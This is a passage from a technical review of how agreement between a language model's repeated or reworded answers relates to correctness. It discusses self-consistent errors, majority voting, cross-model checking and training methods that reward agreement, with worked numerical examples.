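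They tested this on Qwen3-8B with six-option questions, setting the thresholds on the original wordings and then rewording the test questions. With the model's own probabilities and one wording, the lists averaged 2.89 options. The classifier cut this to 1.37 without any paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to its training and then averaging over them cut it only to 1.33, though the averaging made the lists change 16% less when a question was reworded. All of these lists contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the classifier, which was trained on an answer key, and the paraphrases mainly made the lists steadier. Averaging the model's own probabilities over six wordings lowered the share of lists containing the right answer to 86% and made the lists change more under rewording.

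### Missing knowledge or mere format

The split model described earlier gives the same 60–40 mixture of Canberra and Sydney under every wording. Suppose a wording-dependent model always answers Canberra under three of five wordings and always answers Sydney under the other two. Both models have the same vote shares and the same entropy in their pooled answers, 0.67. But the average entropy within a single wording is 0.67 for the split model and zero for the wording-dependent one. Subtracting this average from the pooled entropy gives the part due to wording, which is zero for the split model and 0.67 for the wording-dependent one.

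Disagreement between wordings can still reflect missing knowledge. If a model has only weak associations with either city, a stray word in the question may be enough to change its answer. The disagreement is noise if it is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer, as with the two ways of dating BSkyB's launch, both of which were right. A tester can check which it is with some labelled questions. If a change of format causes as much disagreement on questions the model gets right as on those it gets wrong, the disagreement doesn't help find errors.

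Keeping the answer options in a fixed order can also hide a model's doubt. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times in each of three option orders, the original and two shuffled ones. Its majority answer kept the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Repeating the questions in one order would have shown a lot of agreement, but some of it was only agreement on a letter rather than the content of the answer. Jung and colleagues found the same weakness when they reversed the answer options in psychological questionnaires.

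### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues said that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. They distinguished these errors from confabulations.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model gives it at temperature zero and gives an equivalent answer in all 15 additional samples drawn at temperature 0.5. They test equivalence by mutual entailment, as Kuhn and colleagues did. All other wrong answers are *inconsistent errors*. This definition of self-consistency is strict, since a wrong answer that appears in 80% of samples would meet it only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵).

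Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, using trivia questions and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, and so made up a larger share of their total errors.

The researchers then measured how well several methods could tell right answers from each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC values were:

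| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns, from labelled examples, to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

A value of 0.46 means that the wrong answers looked slightly more certain than the right ones. The definition of a self-consistent error makes such a score almost unavoidable. If every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, so an error can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts half. If 92% of the right answers are also unanimous, AUROC is 0.92 × ½ = 0.46. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54. The other methods' results are more informative because the definition doesn't force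 their scores down. Even the probe, which was trained with an answer key, did noticeably worse on errors that the model repeats.

Recent commercial models also sometimes repeat the same error when asked again. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and drew three extra answers to each question from each model (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). They checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, which left nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Claude. All three extra answers repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's cases and two of Claude's. One of the repeated errors was about the historical origin of the ambulance.

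Agreement with the extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. The confidence the models stated with their answers did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement. Still, the figures suggest that a model's stated confidence can show doubt that its repeated answers don't. But stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence in a different but equivalent way, 4 to 9% of the scores crossed an 80% threshold.

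Rewording the question doesn't necessarily expose a repeated error either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, each worded in several equivalent ways. The models answered about 90% correctly. Of their errors, 60% came on questions where consistency across the wordings was at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

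### Agreement and voting on hard questions

Many systems use agreement to choose answers as well as to detect errors. In *self-consistency*, a method from 2023, a model works through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. Voting amplifies whichever answer is most likely, even if it is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 60%, the majority answer from 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time.

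Bahuguna measured how often this happens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing at least 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions and did less harm on many. The Llama result is weaker evidence than the Qwen one because Llama's accuracy was closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

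The vote share was a poor guide to which majorities to trust:

| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B: majority correct | Llama-3-8B: majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Token probability didn't help choose between a model's conflicting answers. When Qwen gave an answer that differed from its majority answer, the letter it chose was typically still at least 780 million times as probable as the next best option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had settled the answer before the model wrote the letter. If so, the uncertainty would be in which line of reasoning the model produced, and only repeated sampling would reveal it.

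In Ding's much larger main study, 53 students in a graduate course collected 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question and condition. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

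The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. Its vote share reached 80% on 77% of its GPQA results, but 48% of those majorities were wrong, and it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't log the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average vote share (89% against 82%), and both models' majorities were right 48% of the time. Some of the supposed errors may be faults in the answer key, because a few GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled to Ding.

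Ding still found agreement useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples, with no loss of accuracy. When the samples are unanimous, the next one will probably give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Ding, Bahuguna and Tan and colleagues mostly studied models that don't produce long chains of reasoning by default. Comparing one of these with a reasoning model wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two would also differ in their training. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the model's weights. The study ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions with reasoning on and off on five benchmarks, with eight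 samples per problem. It collected 74,944 samples in total, including those from four other models used for comparison.

Althoubi measured how alike a model's errors are with a *collision index*. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and a particular wrong answer a appears n(a) times, then

C = Σ n(a)[n(a) − 1] / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. This is the formula for agreement, applied to the wrong answers only, so it gives the probability that two of them match. If eight samples contain two Canberras, four Sydneys and two Melbournes, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six wrong answers were Sydney, it would be 1.

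The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open answers, and MMLU-Pro is a ten-option test of academic knowledge. If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would come out this way about one time in a thousand. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons share models and problems.

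Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the remaining errors come from different and probably harder problems, where wrong answers might be more alike anyway. To check for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The tenth, AMC at 32B, has the largest rise in the table but is the least trustworthy because only seven problems qualified.

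Reasoning made errors more alike, but voting worked no less well overall. The vote matters most when fewer than half of the samples are correct, because the outcome then depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, so the greater similarity affected far fewer problems. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for models both with and without reasoning.

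Among problems where most samples were wrong, the majority answer was right 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. This difference is in the direction the collision index would predict, but it could easily be due to chance. For Qwen3, agreement was also slightly less useful as a confidence signal with reasoning on. For the 8B version, its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918, which is still high. Agreement evidently works much better on these mathematics problems than on the questions in Bahuguna's study.

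Althoubi presents the concentration of errors as the reason agreement fails, which Bahuguna could not explain. This can only be part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. The collision index also does not show why a chain of reasoning so often leads to the same wrong answer.

### Checking with a second model

If a model's own samples can't reveal an error, another model's might. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a *cross-model probe*. They give the question and the original model's answer to a second model and train a probe on the second model's activations. A weighted average then combines its score with that of a probe on the original model:

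score = (1 − λ) × (original model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

They choose the weight λ by testing different values on held-out questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. A larger second model from a different family seemed to help most. When Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's activations added nothing. The method doesn't need the second model to give a different answer, but it needs labelled examples and access to activations.

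The low overlap seems to conflict with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. The difference is partly in what the two studies count. The 9.6% includes only cases in which the second model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, while the 2025 study includes only questions that both models get wrong. Two models can rarely be wrong on the same question and still give the same answer nearly every time they are.

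Stronger models may also share more errors than the 9.6% suggests. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of them. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as many as expected from how often each model picks each option. In the study that Bahuguna describes, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on the same question 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

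Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

pq + ρ√[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

Suppose the two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept the same 13.0% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this overlap to 11.1%. Reducing each model's error rate to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 9.8%.

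The researchers found similar results in 15 open models. Choosing the second model from a different family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of probe, that share rose slightly. A second model is therefore useful mainly if it is accurate. Agreement between two models from different companies is some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

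### Where stable errors come from

Misconceptions in the training text are the most obvious source of self-consistent errors. A model learns to predict what people write, and people repeat some mistakes very often. If enough documents called Sydney the capital of Australia, the model would learn to answer "Sydney" with high probability, just as it learns common truths. The spread of its answers would not distinguish the two cases. This could also explain why self-consistent errors don't become rarer in larger models, which learn their training text more thoroughly, mistakes included. It might also explain some of the overlap between companies' models, since they train on much of the same text.

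Stable errors can have sources other than popular misconceptions. When BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different patterns, it was probably following an association between Microsoft and messaging software rather than repeating a common claim. Models can also make stable errors in multiple-choice tests by choosing answers based on their position. Farquhar and colleagues also mention systematic failures of reasoning, and training that rewards a model for misleading answers. Ding notes that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the study didn't test whether this had happened to GPT-4.1.

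Some answers scored as stable errors are correct, because the answer key is wrong. The scores don't distinguish these answers from repeated misconceptions. Meyer and colleagues found a question whose answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight.

Researchers don't know how much each source contributes. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments to find out. Zhang and colleagues describe the repeated errors in their study as a stable learned preference, but Bahuguna points out that this names the phenomenon without explaining it.

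Whatever the causes, disagreement can reveal errors only while wrong answers vary more than right ones. How well it works for a particular model therefore depends on the mix of errors. If s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, the AUROC of semantic entropy over all errors is approximately

0.46s + 0.88(1 − s)

using the values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. With s at 20%, this is 0.80, close to the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported. At 50% it is 0.67, and above about 90% it falls below chance. A model can move along this scale while becoming more accurate, if it loses its scattered errors and keeps its repeated ones. Training a model on its own majority answers can move it the same way without any gain in accuracy, by turning scattered errors into repeated ones.

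## What agreement training optimises

Agreement training rewards a model for giving equivalent answers to different wordings of a question. The model can increase this reward by making its probabilities more similar across wordings, which need not reduce its uncertainty, or by putting more of its probability on a single answer, which always does.

### Matching answers and matching probabilities

If a model gives answer a the probability p(a), two independent answers are both a with probability p(a)². The chance that they match is therefore

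agreement = Σ p(a)²

For the split model, which gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% under every wording, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The sum reaches 1 only when one answer has all the probability, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is larger than its square.

A model has *answer-level invariance* if its sampled answers are the same under every wording, and *distribution-level invariance* if its probabilities over answers are. The split model has distribution-level invariance, but it would have to give one city a probability of 100% to get answer-level invariance.

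If the probabilities are p under one wording and q under another, the chance of a match is Σ p(a)q(a), which can be rearranged as

Σ p(a)q(a) = ½[Σ p(a)² + Σ q(a)²] − ½ Σ [p(a) − q(a)]²

The part in the first brackets grows as the two distributions become more concentrated, and the part after the minus sign grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives Canberra 90% under one wording, 60% under another and 30% under a third, with the rest going to Sydney. For the 90% and 30% wordings, the formula gives ½(0.82 + 0.58) − ½(0.72) = 0.34. If training made all three wordings 60–40, the part after the minus sign would be zero and agreement would be 0.52. Agreement could then rise only if the model became more certain, and the reward would keep increasing until the model gave one answer 100%.

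*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a group of recent methods that train a model without correct answers by minimising the entropy of its final answers, and extends the approach across languages. Entropy also reaches its best value, zero, only when one answer has all the probability.

A developer who wants users to see the same answer each time doesn't need the model to be certain of it. A model that gives Canberra 60% under every wording will answer Canberra every time at temperature zero, while still leaving 40% for other answers. This works best for short answers, because when a model reasons at length, picking the most probable token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to its most probable final answer.

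### Why averaging helps

Making a model's probabilities more alike can improve them even if nobody knows the right answer. Let c be the probability of Canberra under one wording and c̄ its average over all the wordings. Let z be 1 if Canberra is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

(c̄ − z)² = average of (c − z)² − average of (c − c̄)²

The left side is the Brier score of the averaged probability. The last term is the variance across wordings, which can't be negative, so the averaged probability never has a worse Brier score than the individual wordings have on average. This follows because squared error is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve.

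The probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.06. If Canberra is correct, the average of the separate scores is 0.22 and the score of the averaged probability is 0.16. If Sydney is correct, these values are 0.42 and 0.36. In both cases, the improvement equals the variance. With more than two possible answers, the same argument applies to each answer and therefore to their total.

The averaged probability can still score worse than the best single wording, which scores 0.01 here if Canberra is correct. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that every wording shares. If the model gives Sydney 100% under all three wordings, the variance is zero, so averaging doesn't improve the score.

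*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a benefit from averaging in vision-language reward models, which score how far a recorded task has progressed towards a goal described in words. Averaging a model's scores over paraphrases of the goal consistently lowered its error. Because this takes one query per paraphrase, the researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give steadier scores, using

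loss = prediction error + λ × variance across paraphrases

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both robustness to rewording and accuracy improved. The prediction error was measured against known progress labels, and that term is essential: without it, the model could have brought the variance to zero by giving every recording the same score.

### What the model learns to match

The effect of agreement training depends on what it uses as a target. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, consider three ways of combining several distributions into one: the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the majority vote. For the wordings that give Canberra 90%, 60% and 30%, the targets are:

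| Target | Canberra | Sydney | Agreement if the model matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | 64% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The geometric mean multiplies each answer's probabilities under the three wordings, takes the cube root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. An answer with zero probability under even one wording therefore gets zero. The majority vote counts only the most probable answer under each wording. Canberra is the most probable answer under two of the three wordings, so it gets 100%.

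Even the average can make a model more certain if training uses it as a reward instead of as a distribution to copy. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under a fixed target, and an equally weighted penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Mohri and colleagues prove that the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × target probability

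If both are 60–40, the products are 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained model gives Canberra 69%. Copying the target would have left it at 60%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewards based on the majority answer drive the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards drawn from a model's own signals generally sharpen the preferences it started with.

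The only information these targets contain about which answer is right comes from the model itself. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) calls a model that answers equivalent inputs differently "demonstrably flawed". If a question has only one correct answer, at least one of the model's differing answers must be wrong, but making them match doesn't reveal which. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues theoretically that accuracy should still improve if the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data.

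A pure agreement objective doesn't require a model's answer to depend on the question. A model that answered "Canberra" to every question about capitals would get a perfect score.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions, each in ten wordings. On 60 of the questions, it gives its majority answer under eight wordings, and that answer is right for 80% of them. On the other 40, it gives its majority answer under six wordings, and that answer is right for 60% of them. The share of wordings that produce an answer is therefore a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Training then makes the model give its majority answer to each question under every wording.

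| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 72% |
| Calibration error of the vote share | 0 | 0.28 |
| Brier score of the vote share | 0.192 | 0.28 |
| AUROC of the vote share | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Before training, the model answers each of the 60 questions correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second product covers the cases in which the majority answer is wrong and the model gives the other one. The probability for each of the remaining 40 questions is 0.52, so the model's average accuracy is 61.6%. After training, the model is right whenever its majority answer is right, which happens on 48 + 24 = 72 of the 100 questions.

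The vote share is now 100% on every question, 28 points above the accuracy, so it no longer helps to find the 28 wrong answers. Before training, 16 of the wrong answers had only six votes, so a user could have checked those questions first.

Accuracy rises because the majority is usually right. If it is right with probability r and has a vote share of v, then on questions with two possible answers training changes accuracy by

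(1 − v)(2r − 1)

This is 0.12 for the 60 questions and 0.08 for the other 40. It would be negative for any group of questions on which the majority was right less than half the time.

A user could have reached 72% accuracy without any training by asking all ten wordings and taking a vote. Training provides the same accuracy from one query instead of ten, and it could have done so without the loss of calibration. If the trained model had given every wording of a question the same 80–20 or 60–40 distribution, choosing the most probable answer would have been right 72% of the time, with an agreement of 1. The model's probabilities would still have had a calibration error of zero, a Brier score of 0.192 and an AUROC of 0.62.

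Real vote shares are often less informative than those in the example. In Bahuguna's study, Llama-3-8B's majority answers were right about 30% of the time whether the vote was close or nearly unanimous, so training that model to its majority would have lost little useful information. The example also treats every question separately, whereas training changes weights that the model uses for all questions, so real training can do better or worse than a vote.

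### Swarm distillation

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced *swarm distillation*, an early method for training on agreement alone, without labelled answers. The model answers a question under one prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer under another. Every prompt serves as both teacher and student, and training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed at each step.

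Hejabi and colleagues later proved that this pulls every prompt towards the average distribution. If the teachers have distributions q₁ to q_K with average q̄, and the student has distribution p, then

average of KL(qᵢ ‖ p) = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + average of KL(qᵢ ‖ q̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The last term doesn't depend on the student, so training can only reduce the distance to the average. In principle, then, swarm distillation aims for distribution-level invariance and can leave a 60–40 split as it is.

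In practice, when Zhou and colleagues updated all the weights of T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, it ended up giving nearly the same label to every example on almost all of the datasets. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 8.9%. The theorem doesn't predict this collapse. One possible reason is random drift, in which sampling an answer makes it a little more likely next time, and a label can't be sampled again once its probability reaches zero.

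The researchers used two safeguards. They trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and they stopped training according to *Fleiss' kappa*:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model picked labels at random for each prompt, in its overall proportions. If a model says "yes" 95% of the time, Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so an agreement of 0.92 gives a kappa of only 0.16. Kappa therefore penalizes a model for giving the same answer to every question. It doesn't penalize errors that differ between questions, so a model that always said "yes" when the correct answer was "no", and "no" when it was "yes", could have a kappa of 1.

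With both safeguards, accuracy rose on nine of 11 datasets. Kappa rose on eight, but not always on the same ones:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6% | 75.2% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 27.8% | 34.2% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| ANLI R1 | 34.6% | 38.4% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| WSC | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.26 | 0.46 |

In RTE and ANLI, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. In HellaSwag it chooses the best ending to a passage, and in WSC it identifies what a pronoun refers to. Using kappa to decide when to stop training worked badly on WSC, where the model became much more consistent but lost 11 points of accuracy. Stopping earlier would have improved accuracy, but finding the right point required labelled examples.

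These accuracies come from averaging the model's probabilities over all the prompts, both before and after training. The gains are therefore in addition to any gain from averaging, unlike in the 100-question example. The largest gain was on RTE, the dataset Zhou and colleagues used to tune their settings. They also tried training the model on each prompt using only its answers to that prompt. This raised HellaSwag accuracy to 32.5%, so most of the gain there didn't depend on agreement between prompts, but it had almost no effect on RTE.

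### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues designed *Flip-Flop Consistency* to avoid pulling the model's answers under good wordings towards its answers under bad ones. For each training question, the method finds the model's most probable label under each wording. If more than half of the wordings produce the same label, that label becomes a *pseudo-label*, a training target that comes from the model's own output. Otherwise, training skips the question.

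The main part of the loss is the average, over all V wordings, of the negative logarithm of the pseudo-label's probability:

−(1/V) Σ ln p(pseudo-label | wording)

The loss is smallest when the model gives the pseudo-label, the answer that won the vote, a probability of 100% under every wording. A six-to-four vote therefore has the same target as a unanimous one. A five-to-five vote has no target, so the question is skipped. This removes the questions on which the model is most divided, but the targets for the rest don't preserve any of its doubt.

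A second part, the alignment loss, selects the wordings that favour the majority label most strongly and pulls the predictions for the other wordings towards the average of the selected ones. That average can be less than fully certain, but it tends to be confident because it excludes the doubtful wordings. The pull is stronger when the gap in confidence is larger. The method also brings the predictions for the selected wordings closer to each other.

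The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, with four to 15 wordings per dataset. Average agreement rose by 11.62 percentage points, and mean F1 rose by 8.94 points. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. On the same model, swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40 points.

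The pseudo-labels did most of the work. Without the alignment loss, agreement rose by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36. More than half of the total gain in F1 came from two datasets, HellaSwag and ANLI R1, and three others gained almost nothing or got worse:

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.9% | 77.0% | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| ANLI R1 | 52.3% | 78.9% | 39.2 | 58.4 |
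| CB | 46.7% | 50.3% | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| WSC | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |

In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Before training, the model had one of the highest agreement rates on this dataset and by far the lowest F1. It probably answered "no" to nearly every question, since F1 is low when a model rarely finds the positive cases. Training on the majority answer reinforced this. Hejabi and colleagues conclude that the consensus is unreliable where the original model performs poorly and varies a lot between wordings.

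The large gains elsewhere are unlikely to come only from memorizing majority answers. The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another in 80 combinations, excluding CB, WSC and WiC as training sets. F1 rose in 74 combinations and agreement in 64. The model may have learned to handle the prompt templates better, which would help it use knowledge it already had.

Hejabi and colleagues trained their models on targets that didn't require correct answers, but they chose which version of each model to keep by its F1 on labelled validation questions. Selecting this way would have tended to reject versions that had become consistently wrong, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer trained for agreement with no labels at all.

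They also didn't evaluate calibration or whether the model could decline to answer. This matters because training on the pseudo-labels pushes the model to be more certain than the method's measure of agreement requires. That measure compares the most probable label under each wording, so a model could reach 100% agreement while giving each of those labels a probability of 60%.

### PS-GRPO and Con-RAG

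*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses reinforcement learning instead of pseudo-labels in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a system searches for documents and gives them to a model along with the question. Rewording the question can change both which documents the search finds and how the model reads them.

The training method, Paraphrased Set Group Relative Policy Optimization (PS-GRPO), builds on GRPO, which samples a group of answers, gives each a reward and makes the above-average ones more likely. PS-GRPO samples four answers to each of six paraphrases. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to answers for the *other* paraphrases:

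reward = (1/M) Σ similarity(this answer, other answer)

where M is the number of comparisons. To save computation, the researchers compare each answer with only three others, one from each of three paraphrases. They measure similarity with BLEU, which counts overlapping words and short phrases. They call the resulting system Con-RAG.

With short answers, this reward favours whatever the model already says most often. Suppose 60% of answers are Canberra and 40% are Sydney, and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A Canberra answer receives 0.6 on average and a Sydney answer 0.4, while the overall average is 0.52. Training therefore makes Canberra more likely, which increases its reward further. If 60% of answers were Sydney, training would make Sydney more likely instead.

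A narrow majority pushes the model about as hard as a clear one. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With many samples, this turns the two rewards into +0.82 and −1.22 for a 60–40 split, and into +0.96 and −1.04 for a 52–48 split. In a small sample, however, the answer the model gives less often overall will sometimes win the majority.

When correct answers are available, the researchers add a term for accuracy:

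reward = α × similarity + γ × accuracy

The similarity and accuracy rewards each have a weight of 1, and accuracy is measured by word overlap with the correct answer. A wrong answer can still earn the similarity reward, but training now favours right answers on which the paraphrases agree, because they earn more.

The clearest comparison uses Qwen-2.5-3B on the TriviaQA question set. *Exact match* requires the output to be identical to the correct answer, while *relaxed match* only requires the output to contain it. Another language model judged whether answers to paraphrases of the same question were consistent.

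| Reward | Exact match | Relaxed match | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Similarity only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding similarity alone raised exact match from 42.0% to 51.5%, but relaxed match rose by only one point. The researchers cite the exact-match gain as evidence that this reward improves accuracy. Much of the gain probably came from the model giving the bare answer more often, not from knowing more answers. Relaxed match can also mislead, because a long output can mention the right answer without choosing it. With both rewards, relaxed match rose by ten points, so the combination does seem to have made the model right more often.

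Correct answers indirectly helped even the similarity-only result. The model that wrote the short-answer paraphrases was given the correct answer, which kept the paraphrases from changing the question. Without the answer, the model could turn "What nationality was Person X?" into a question about ethnic background. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, paraphrases written without the answer lowered exact match from 37.0% to 27.4%, while those written with it lowered exact match only to 36.4%. Rewarding a model for agreement across faulty paraphrases would train it to ignore real differences in meaning.

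For questions that need longer answers, the researchers rewarded similarity alone. They added a small penalty for moving away from the original model, because trivial or wrong answers could otherwise maximize the reward. Llama-3.1-8B's judged consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on ELI5, which asks for simple explanations, and from 53.2% to 59.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. The researchers report no error bars, so these small changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

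When the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which compares meaning, word overlap on Natural Questions fell from 22.8% to 18.5%, but judged consistency stayed about the same. This suggests the gain in consistency didn't come only from repeating the same words.

On Natural Questions, similarity rewards also produced higher judged accuracy (59%) than rewarding word overlap with a reference answer (52%), but the untrained model scored 61%. The comparison therefore mainly shows that rewarding overlap with one reference answer lowered accuracy, although the researchers infer from it that agreement between paraphrases is the better training signal.

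The paper suggests that agreement helps because correct answers recur across wordings and documents more often than invented ones do. This is plausible for scattered errors, but not for the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which recur in every sample. The paper accepts that training can produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that these are still better than inconsistent wrong answers, which are unpredictable and contradictory. That may be true for a company that needs to give every customer the same answer, but a system that detects errors by comparing several answers would miss the consistent ones.

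### Rewording questions with known answers

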